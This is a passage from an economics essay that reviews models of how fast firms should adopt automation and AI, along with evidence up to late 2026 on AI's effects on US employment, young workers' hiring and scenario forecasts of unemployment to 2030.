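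Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower path causes a loss worth 2.5 years of average earnings. The worker bears about half of this, and the rest, 1.29 years of earnings or about $95,000, falls on other people in the queue. If the employer waited another five years, until the queue had shortened, the loss to others would be only 0.46 years of earnings. With twice the capacity, the loss to others at the peak would be 0.31 years.

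Severance pay cannot fully correct this. Even a company that fully compensated its own staff for their losses would ignore the people other companies had laid off, so it would sometimes automate at the peak when waiting would be better for society.

The February 2026 version of *Too Fast to Adjust* treats retraining capacity and adoption speed as complements, so the more people a country can retrain, the faster it should adopt the technology. It also treats speed as the combined result of many firms' decisions, which policy can influence, rather than a fixed property of the technology.

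### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Automation can be too fast even without a queue. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the fact that displaced workers take a long time to reach better work and have trouble borrowing in the meantime.

Suppose a company replaces its payroll clerks now instead of phasing the change in. One clerk earns $10,000 less this year but $11,000 more next year, once she has found a job in a more productive economy. If she can borrow at 5 percent interest, she comes out ahead, because she can borrow $10,000 now and repay $10,500 next year. If she has no savings and no bank will lend to her, she has to cut her spending on rent and food by $10,000 now. She might be willing to give up $15,000 next year to avoid that, which is more than the $11,000 she gains.

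A company uses the interest rate to compare profits in different years, so it treats a displaced worker as if she could borrow. In a standard economic model this does not reduce efficiency, because a change in wages moves income from some people to others, and everyone can exchange money this year for money next year on the same terms. When displaced workers cannot borrow, firms automate too early, because they ignore that workers' incomes fall when they most need the money.

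Both obstacles are necessary for this result. If people could change occupation at once, any fall in their pay would be permanent, so they would have no higher future earnings to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, they could support themselves with loans while they moved. Beraja and Zorzi prove that when both obstacles are severe enough, a tax on automation combined with a policy that influences how many people change occupation can make displaced workers better off and leave everyone else no worse off, so the argument for slowing automation does not depend on wanting to redistribute income.

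To measure the effect, they fitted a larger model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. About 10 percent of workers change occupation each year at the start, and those who do permanently lose 18 percent of their productivity. Without any policy, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. At the best speed, it would take 22 years to get that far. To slow it down, the government would tax investment in automation at about 5 percent at first, raise the rate to about 7 percent over a decade, and lower it to roughly zero by year 25.

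The slower path brings a modest overall gain, worth as much as a permanent 0.20 percent rise in spending. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000, while workers in other occupations lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. Because this version uses only the tax, the promise that nobody would lose does not apply to it. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper had put the overall gain at 4 percent, twenty times as much, so the estimate depends heavily on how the economists build the model.

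They calculate that wage supplements would have to cost about $19,000 per affected worker, or $1.1 trillion in total, to help as much as the tax does. Slowing adoption looks attractive in their model partly because they assume governments will not pay for direct help on that scale.

Beraja and Zorzi expect the problem to be less relevant to AI that works with language, because such AI tends to affect skilled, better-paid people who can borrow more easily. That seems right for lawyers and financial analysts, but less so for the secretaries and office clerks whom Manning and Aguirre found to be highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Beraja and Zorzi also found larger gains from slowing automation in numerical experiments where the pay gap between automated and other occupations widened faster than it did after 1980. The 0.20 percent estimate may therefore be too low if AI spreads faster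 than earlier office technology did.

### Taxing a technology and slowing its progress

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) makes the more familiar argument that adoption should be slow because an extra dollar matters more to people whose income has just collapsed. In the model, a new technology takes over certain groups of jobs, and workers leave those jobs at a steady rate. Everyone benefits in the end, but workers earn less while they remain in the affected jobs.

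The best tax on the technology depends on how much it lowers the pay of workers in the old jobs, how much less those workers can spend than other people, and how many of them are still in those jobs. These reasons for the tax weaken as workers move to other work, so the tax should fall to zero over time. It should fall faster if higher pay in the old jobs discourages workers from leaving.

People leave routine jobs very slowly. Americans who held these jobs in 1985 had 16 percent less income growth by 2007 than comparable workers, so they suffered about 70 percent of the fall in relative pay in those occupations. Most would have escaped it if they had been able to leave quickly. Lehr and Restrepo infer that only 2.7 percent left each year. At that rate, 58 out of 100 would still be there after twenty years if none retired.

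They conclude that the best policy would have been a tax on automation technology of 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, phased out afterwards. Automation reduced the welfare of workers in the affected jobs by 1 to 3 percent, and the tax would have removed that loss. They also find that Colombia, which cut its tariffs rapidly from 1990, would have been right to move that fast only if 20 percent of affected workers could move each year, while the actual figure was about 3 percent.

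Lehr and Restrepo show why slower technical progress would not have been as good as a tax on automation. Suppose a machine can do a job for $90 that used to cost $100, so a worker who competes with it can charge no more than $90. A $5 tax raises the machine's price to $95, so the worker can charge $95 too. The government collects the $5 and can give it back to households. If the machine instead cost $95 because engineers had made less progress, the worker could still charge $95, but the extra $5 would pay for materials and effort, leaving no revenue to give back to households.

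A small tax therefore wastes very little, whereas slower progress gives up some of the benefit of every machine. Lehr and Restrepo find no benefit from slower technical progress for routine jobs or Chinese imports, even if the government does nothing else. In their model, faster progress always raises welfare once the best tax is in place. These results support slowing the use of a technology to help workers, but not slowing its invention.

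The two studies agree on a temporary tax of 5 to 10 percent, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both draw on the same research by the economist G. M. Cortes into the pay of routine workers. Both also cover a period in which automation took decades, and neither fitted a model to AI.

### Skills that mostly new workers acquire

Workers cannot always keep up with a new technology, even when it creates jobs. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared how American men moved into growing occupations after two waves of invention: electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing from 1900, and computers and communications from 1980.

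Employment grew quickly in the occupations that gained from manufacturing inventions, and men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men. After 1980, pay rose quickly in the occupations that used computers most, but employment in them hardly grew relative to other occupations until after 2000. The rise in pay shows that employers wanted more of these workers decades before they could get them. Over forty years, the shift in employment was about half as large as in the earlier period, and nearly all of it came from men under 30.

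Adão and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to skills. They scored each occupation by how much manual, routine and cognitive work it involved. The occupations that grew after 1980 differed much more from the rest of the economy than the factory jobs of 1900 had. A farmhand could learn assembly-line work more easily than a 45-year-old machinist could become a systems analyst. The scores for 1900 are uncertain because they are based on modern descriptions of each occupation. Adão and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that skills account for the whole difference.

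In their model, people already at work when computers arrived could expect to see about half of the eventual shift in employment in their lifetimes. For manufacturing, they saw almost all of it. When older workers cannot move, the gains arrive later and go mostly to future generations. If older workers could move fairly easily, the welfare loss from the slow transition would be about a third smaller.

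In the model by Adão and colleagues, it is harmful when workers are slow to move, whereas in the other three models it helps when firms are slow to adopt. Adão and colleagues do not calculate a best speed of adoption, but their findings suggest a limit on how fast an economy can absorb a new technology. They assume that people spend 36 years in the workforce on average, with the same chance of leaving in any year, so replacing half of it would take 25 years. If the jobs that AI creates need skills unlike those of the people it displaces, new workers will gradually fill them, but a transition of 4.4 years would be over long before enough of these workers had arrived.

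### Retirement, new tasks and postponed gains

Levy Yeyati assumes that every job AI takes over displaces somebody, but some people would have retired anyway, as many farmers did, and employers can leave those positions empty. At a retirement rate of 2 percent a year, which Lehr and Restrepo use, about a quarter of the people in the affected jobs would retire during a 14.6-year transition, but only 8 percent would during a 4.4-year one. Retirements would therefore reduce displacement much more on the slower path, so his estimate of the added cost of faster adoption is probably too low.

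He may also overstate the cost. The model does not track people's ages, so in it someone who gives up after a long wait loses as many future years of work as someone who gives up at once. If training capacity grows by 5 percent a year, the welfare threshold falls from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. Governments facing a crisis might expand training faster than that.

The three models that favour slower adoption largely leave out new tasks. In these models, displaced workers move into existing occupations, where pay tends to fall as more of them arrive. The effect of adding new tasks would depend on when they appeared. If new job titles continue to come from inventions that help workers, and not from automation, faster automation would lengthen the time between losing old work and finding new work. But if the same AI systems also help people start new kinds of business, faster adoption would bring both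 the job losses and the new work sooner. Levy Yeyati's February version includes an extension in which new tasks spread at their own speed, but his November estimates do not use it.

The models may also undercount what people lose by waiting. Levy Yeyati assumes that productivity ends at the same level on both paths, so people lose a few years of a fixed gain by waiting. If AI also sped up later discoveries, the loss would grow with time. Lehr and Restrepo leave out the possibility that early adopters teach other firms how to use a technology, which could mean that adoption is already too slow. For similar reasons, Beraja and Zorzi do not conclude that governments must impose a net tax on automation. Many tax systems subsidise investment, and temporarily reducing the subsidy would have the same effect as a tax. Their estimated gain is only 0.20 percent, so if their model omits even a modest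 benefit from earlier adoption, that benefit could cancel out the gain.

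## What AI has done to employment up to late 2026

The American unemployment figures do not yet look like the faster of Levy Yeyati's two paths. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), and 61.8 percent of people aged 16 and over were in the labour force. Payroll employment fell by 6,000 from October, whereas economists had expected it to rise by 86,000. The miss matters less than it seems because the survey of employers can reliably detect only monthly changes of about 122,000 or more, according to the notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which by most estimates is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero.

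A low unemployment rate can hide people leaving the labour force, and some commentators saw this in the November figures. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that the rate had fallen for "the wrong reason", because the labour force had shrunk by 178,000 in a month and by a million in a year. But Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains that the one-year fall is probably an artefact, because each January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates without revising the earlier months, which makes the series jump. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year. That was slower than the year before, when it grew by more than a million, but the share of people of prime working age with a job was steady at 80.7 percent.

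### Use of AI by firms and workers

Between 17 and 20 percent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms are more likely to use it, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that around the turn of the year 18 percent of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers.

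Surveys of workers give even higher figures. Jeffrey Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 percent of workers were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably use it even though their employer has not adopted AI.

Growth in AI adoption is harder to measure than its level because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It had asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable (Federal Reserve 2026). Under the old question, adoption rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent said they would be using AI within six months, and by the end of June roughly that share were. In spring 2026, between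 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it within another six months, which suggests steady growth rather than a sudden jump. None of these surveys measures how much work AI does in each firm, so a law office where one partner drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that handles most of its claims with AI.

### What each position predicts

| | Demand for labour holds up | AI replaces labour generally |
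|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Rise in exposed occupations | Rise across the economy |
| Hiring | Falls in exposed occupations, grows elsewhere | Falls almost everywhere |
| Finding a job | Slower for people who must change occupation | Slower for nearly everyone |
| Participation | Falls mainly among older displaced workers | Falls at all ages |

Both sides expect fewer openings in the occupations most exposed to AI but disagree about the rest of the economy, so poor employment figures from the exposed occupations cannot show which side is right.

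Layoffs in the United States are low. Employers laid off or dismissed 1.6 million people in October 2026, or 1.0 percent of all employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026). That was 324,000 fewer than a year earlier. Job openings rose by 569,000 over the same year, to 7.7 million. Hiring is slow, at 3.4 percent of employment a month. When firms neither hire nor fire much, workers are fairly secure in their jobs, but job seekers take longer to find one. School-leavers and graduates suffer most from this, whether or not AI is involved.

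Job-finding is the least reassuring of the four measures. In November, 28.0 percent of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger calls this a false signal, because the number of people unemployed for 15 weeks or more has hardly changed, while the number who recently lost or left a job has fallen. If two million of eight million unemployed people have been out of work long-term and 900,000 of the others find jobs, the long-term share rises from 25 to 28 percent even though nobody is worse off. His arithmetic is right, but it also means that a year of gradual improvement has done little for those who had been out of work longest.

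National figures like these can rule out a very fast shock but not a slow one. On Levy Yeyati's faster path, AI would displace about 4.6 percent of the workforce in the first year, or some 650,000 people a month, and layoffs could hardly have fallen at the same time. His slower path would begin with about 150,000 a month. Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects displacement that works out to 125,000 a month, or 8 percent of October's layoffs. Displacement on that scale could already be under way without showing clearly in the totals.

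### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence that AI has affected employment concerns young workers, who are too few to move the national averages much. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using earlier ratings of which tasks a language model could take over or speed up.

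Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

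Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Young people as a whole also did not lose many jobs at these firms. The exposed occupations had employed 57 percent of them, so the decline there reduced their total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those points.

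The decline came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers in these occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large as among young workers in the least exposed occupations. But in California, another group of researchers found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the effect on employment depends on how people use AI. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude, which are classified by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works through it with the model (augmentation). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common. Augmentation had no clear effect on young workers and was associated with slightly faster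 growth, of about 2 points, for workers in their forties. Similarly, Autor and colleagues found in a century of patents that augmentation was associated with new work, while automation was not. The difference between automation and augmentation is also hard to explain by anything that affects all office work equally.

One interpretation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they pick up on the job. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. But in occupations with few graduates, the employment gap between work that is more and less exposed to AI extends to people up to age 30, so a few years' experience seems to protect a receptionist less than an engineer.

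### Lower pay through worse first jobs

Salaries have hardly changed in response to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between more and less exposed occupations, either among existing employees or in the starting pay of young recruits. One reason may be that pay is slow to fall when demand for a kind of work falls, which economists call wage rigidity. An employer who needs fewer junior analysts will usually hire fewer before lowering the salary on offer. The pay records also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where AI exposure is highest.

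Young people can still earn less if they end up in different jobs, even when the pay for each job stays the same. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This 13 percent loss is much larger than the roughly 2 percent that would-be telephone operators lost to automatic exchanges, but it covers only first earnings and may shrink.

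*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found the reverse of the Stanford result. Real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower after 2023 where people used AI heavily, but there was no effect on employment. The paper did not separate age groups, so its employment figures could easily hide a fall confined to workers under 26. The wage result is harder to accept as an effect of AI, because it is largest among low-paid service workers, at 24.3 percent, and absent among top earners, whose work generative AI would seem to affect most. Pay for the lowest earners had risen unusually fast in the hiring boom after the pandemic, and some of the slowdown may reflect the end of that boom.

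### The missing white-collar jobs

A broader measure covers office workers of all ages. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to about 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

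Unlike the 700,000, which is a count of jobs, the 1.5 million depends on a trend line. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, puts the gap at twice that size. It extends the 1.9 percent annual growth of 2015 to 2019, whereas the period from 2005 includes the financial crisis. Small differences in the assumed rate add up. Starting from 30 million jobs, seven years of growth at 1.9 percent gives about 900,000 more jobs than seven years at 1.5 percent. Neither trend was bound to continue, particularly once the labour force was growing more slowly.

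AI is also a poor explanation for the start of the decline. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that these sectors, which include finance, information and business services, went from adding 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 to losing 19,000 a month afterwards. In spring 2023 ChatGPT was a few months old, and few firms had reorganised anything around it. Axios attributes the losses to firms correcting their excessive hiring during the pandemic, simplifying work processes, and cutting costs in anticipation of what AI would do. The last cause is hard to classify, since a firm that stops recruiting because of what it expects from AI has cut jobs because of AI, even if the software never does the work.

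The decline may also have stopped in some of the affected sectors. Professional and business services added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, but information firms lost another 33,000 in the three months to October. Entry-level openings look weaker than total employment. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

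### Other countries and call centres

If AI is responsible, similar patterns should appear wherever firms use it. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, without a visible fall in total employment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites similar findings on young recruits in Britain. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak job market for the young can have other causes, which a study of exposed occupations alone would have missed.

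The most detailed records come from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they compared workers who adopted chatbots with those who did not, and workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not. They found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, which is too little to make many people redundant. This design is stronger than a comparison of occupations because it measures who used the tools. But the survey followed people who already had jobs, so it could miss the reduced hiring that the American evidence suggests.

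Call centres are a test case because AI can already do much of their work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by Revelio Labs, which analyses online career profiles and other workforce data, found that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as firms took up chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the call centre workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, mostly for less pay. So far this is a slow contraction of the kind that cost Swedish workers a few percent of their career earnings. But the jobs that call centre workers moved to are a worry, because AI can do much of that work too.

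### Interest rates, the pandemic and the choice of data

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, and firms that stop expanding usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off, so higher rates alone could cause a shortage of jobs for young people. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young people in occupations exposed to AI are struggling, but they call the AI explanation flawed, pointing to the rate increases and to job postings that were already falling before ChatGPT.

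In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows how far, in percentage points, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth.

| Differences taken into account | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
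| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Scope for working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The industries most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, whereas the 2022 rate increases also hit technology firms that depended on investors' money. However, leaving out technology firms and computer occupations hardly changes the result, and the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

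Education is the more serious problem. Allowing for it halves the estimate, and with all three factors included the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between a shortfall of 19 points and a small gain. Graduates' occupations may be doing badly because AI is good at exactly what universities teach, in which case removing the effect of education removes part of the effect of AI. But if graduates' prospects were worsening anyway, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, summarised by All4Ed (2026), an education policy group, supports the second explanation. It finds that young graduates' advantage over high-school leavers in avoiding unemployment is the smallest since the late 1970s, mainly because graduates' chances of finding a job have been declining for decades.

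Excess hiring during the pandemic explains some of the fall but probably not all of it. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since dropped by 30 points. The drop had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, when a simple correction should have ended, but it continued for more than three years. Cheap credit may also have inflated employment in 2018–19, so a correction could have gone below that level, but a further 17 points is a lot to attribute to the end of a hiring boom.

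The findings vary by data source. In *AI and Jobs* (2025), Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group used the government's household survey and found no sign that AI was pushing exposed workers into unemployment, out of the labour force or into other occupations. That survey is nationally representative but includes few young workers in each occupation. ADP's records are plentiful but over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. The American Community Survey, which is much larger than the household survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records for the same years.

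Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced most of this disagreement to particular industries. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar shortfalls, of 21 and 23 points. In education, health and public administration, the ADP records show a shortfall of 7 points, but in the national survey the most exposed occupations grew about 25 points faster than the least exposed. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for perhaps half of that lead. The rest could reflect young people taking office jobs in hospitals, schools and town halls when they would once have gone to a bank or a consultancy. If so, the payroll study measured a real loss of openings in private business but missed some of the move to other sectors that followed.

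Payroll data show that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. This pattern is what we would expect if AI were the cause, but the states with the most use may also have had the largest technology boom to recover from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody can yet say whether that part is a quarter or most of it.

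### Entrants now, and possibly incumbents later

However much of the change is due to AI, employers have so far kept their staff and hired fewer newcomers, much as AT&T kept its experienced operators and stopped hiring girls. Most of the newcomers who were not hired have found other work, often at lower pay. This is adjustment as the optimists describe it, but it harms people who are not counted as displaced because they never had the job. It has also been slower than some in the industry predicted. Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career changes* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he was "pretty wrong" and had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now.

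These results measure the effects of older models. On one test of software engineering, the share of problems that AI could solve rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, so AI systems improved greatly between the two Danish surveys, and they have improved a great deal since. The American Community Survey comparison also stops in 2024. Even the payroll study, which runs to June 2026, mostly measures how firms responded to tools they had bought and learned to use some time before. If firms automate in bursts, as AT&T's history suggests they may, several years of little change in employment are weak evidence about the years that follow.

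Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI, like comparing regions by their exposure to Chinese imports, also misses any effect common to all of them. The ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used describe what a model of GPT-4's generation could do. If newer systems began to reduce hiring in the occupations rated as less exposed too, the measured gap between those and the more exposed occupations would shrink while the total effect grew.

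How long experienced workers remain protected depends on what has protected them so far. If it is tacit knowledge, the protection will last only as long as AI remains poor at the judgment people acquire on the job. If firms are merely reluctant to dismiss people they know, a recession could quickly end that reluctance. Firms also need junior staff to become senior staff, so those that train fewer now may in ten years have either a shortage of experienced people or a strong reason to automate their work.

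If AI's effect on employment worsened, the first sign would probably be falling employment among people over 35 in exposed occupations, or young people failing to find work in less exposed ones. In the payroll records, employment was still growing for both groups up to June 2026.

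## How much unemployment a rapid transition could cause

American unemployment could rise from 4.0 percent in November 2026 to above 10 percent without any permanent fall in the demand for human labour. If AI displaced 0.8 percent of the workforce a month and each displaced worker took ten months to find a job, unemployment would be 8 percentage points higher, even though everyone eventually found work. Labour adjustment can therefore cause high unemployment if workers move between jobs slowly.

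Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate how large this effect could be in the United States by 2030. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Anthropic published the paper in September under the Anthropic Institute's name. Its lead author, Anton Korinek, took the pessimistic side in the Wall Street Journal debate.

### From automated tasks to unemployed workers

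The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62.4 percent of them, and AI takes over tasks only there. The other group includes electricians, cooks and care workers. The share of human work that disappears is

net loss of tasks = *m* × *d* × *ψ* × (1 − *ρ*),

where *m* is the share of all work that AI can affect, *d* is the share of that work for which people actually use it, *ψ* is the part of this use that is automation and not augmentation, and *ρ* is the number of new tasks for people per automated task. In the extreme scenario, this is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 1, or 27 percent.

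Suppose people used to do 100 equally large tasks, 62 of them cognitive. AI takes over 27 of the cognitive ones, which leaves 35 cognitive tasks and 38 others. If the whole workforce eventually spreads evenly over the remaining 73 tasks, cognitive occupations end up with 48 percent of the jobs instead of 62, a fall of a little over a fifth. They lose a smaller share of their jobs than of their tasks because demand for the cognitive work that people still do rises as the economy gets richer.

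Pay in cognitive occupations would have to drop sharply at first to keep everyone there employed. Korinek and colleagues assume that it falls slowly, closing half of the remaining gap to that level each year. Until it has fallen far enough, firms want fewer cognitive workers than they have. They first stop replacing people who quit, which normally cuts about 7 percent of positions a year, and then lay off the rest of the surplus. But workers quit less when other jobs are hard to find. In the model, quits fall by about a quarter if the chance of finding a job halves, so firms lay off more people at a time when those people will struggle to find new work.

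Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups of occupations, but they are less likely to be hired outside their own. In normal times, a month of searching in the other group is as effective as 0.17 months of searching by someone who already belongs to it. The economists chose this figure to match the share of job-finders who change groups, which is one in seven. In the extreme scenario they lower it to 0.04, so an unemployed accountant who applies for electricians' jobs is one twenty-fifth as likely to be hired as an unemployed electrician.

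### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and differ in what happens afterwards.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
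| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Value of searching in the other group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The results are for the start of 2030, and the table compares GDP and pay with what they would have been without AI.

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
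| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 11.9 percent unemployment in the extreme scenario exceeds the annual peak of nearly 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. Whether it would count as mass unemployment depends on how long it lasted, and the model does not project beyond that point.

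Unemployment rises faster than the number of jobs lost. In the substantial scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets readers try their own assumptions, AI displaces about 2.5 percent of all workers from cognitive occupations by 2030. About seven in ten of them, or 1.8 percent of all workers, have already moved to other work. In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose jobs equal to about 13 percent of the labour force. Other occupations have absorbed only about 5 percent, or fewer than four in ten of the displaced workers, although pay in those occupations is a third higher than it would have been. Growing occupations in the extreme scenario advertise jobs for half of the workers they lack each month, twice the share in the substantial scenario, so slow recruiting is not the main obstacle.

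The scenarios differ little until after 2027, so an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent in late 2026 is compatible with any of them. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, though an unrelated economic shock could obscure the first signs.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The unemployment figures depend heavily on wage rigidity. Korinek and colleagues tested this by rerunning the extreme scenario with the same AI but different speeds of wage adjustment.

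| Time for half of the pay gap to close | Cognitive pay compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully flexible pay) | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 year | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 2.4 years | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 7 years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

With fully flexible pay, unemployment would be lower than it is now. An analyst who would have earned $80,000 without AI would keep her job and earn about $46,000. With very rigid pay, she would earn slightly more than $82,000 if she kept her job, but nearly a quarter of her colleagues would be out of work. An unemployment forecast is therefore of little use for judging how much harm AI does unless it comes with a pay forecast.

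Flexible pay does not reduce the total loss either. By a rough calculation from these results, the combined pay of cognitive workers falls by 43 percent when pay is fully flexible and by 26 percent when it is very rigid. This is because lower pay creates few extra jobs in this model. Korinek and colleagues assume that a business needs its different tasks in fairly fixed proportions, so it does not want many more contracts drafted when lawyers' pay falls. Pay therefore has to fall a long way before firms employ everyone. A smaller cut would be enough if firms could substitute more easily between tasks, but published estimates of how easily they can do so vary widely.

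Nobody knows which row of the table is most realistic. People who keep their jobs rarely take a nominal pay cut, which suggests the slowest adjustment. Employers change the pay they offer new recruits much more readily, and displaced workers who find new jobs often accept 10 to 20 percent less. Korinek and colleagues chose one year as a compromise, arguing that pay becomes more flexible after a large and obviously permanent shock. So far, AI has reduced the hiring of young Americans in exposed occupations with hardly any change in salaries, which looks more like the slow end of the range. But the effects so far are small, and employers might behave differently if a fifth of office jobs were disappearing.

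### The cost of compensating the losers

In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent while GDP rises by a third. Gains to workers in other occupations roughly offset cognitive workers' losses, and the increase in GDP goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

Without AI, cognitive workers would have earned about 37 percent of GDP. They lose 31 percent of that, which equals 11.6 percent of GDP without AI, or about 9 percent of the larger GDP with it. A transfer of this size would keep their income at its level without AI and still leave everyone else considerably better off. It would cost about as much as Social Security (federal pensions) and Medicare (federal health care for older people) combined. Korinek and colleagues point out that no country has made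 transfers on this scale in response to a new technology.

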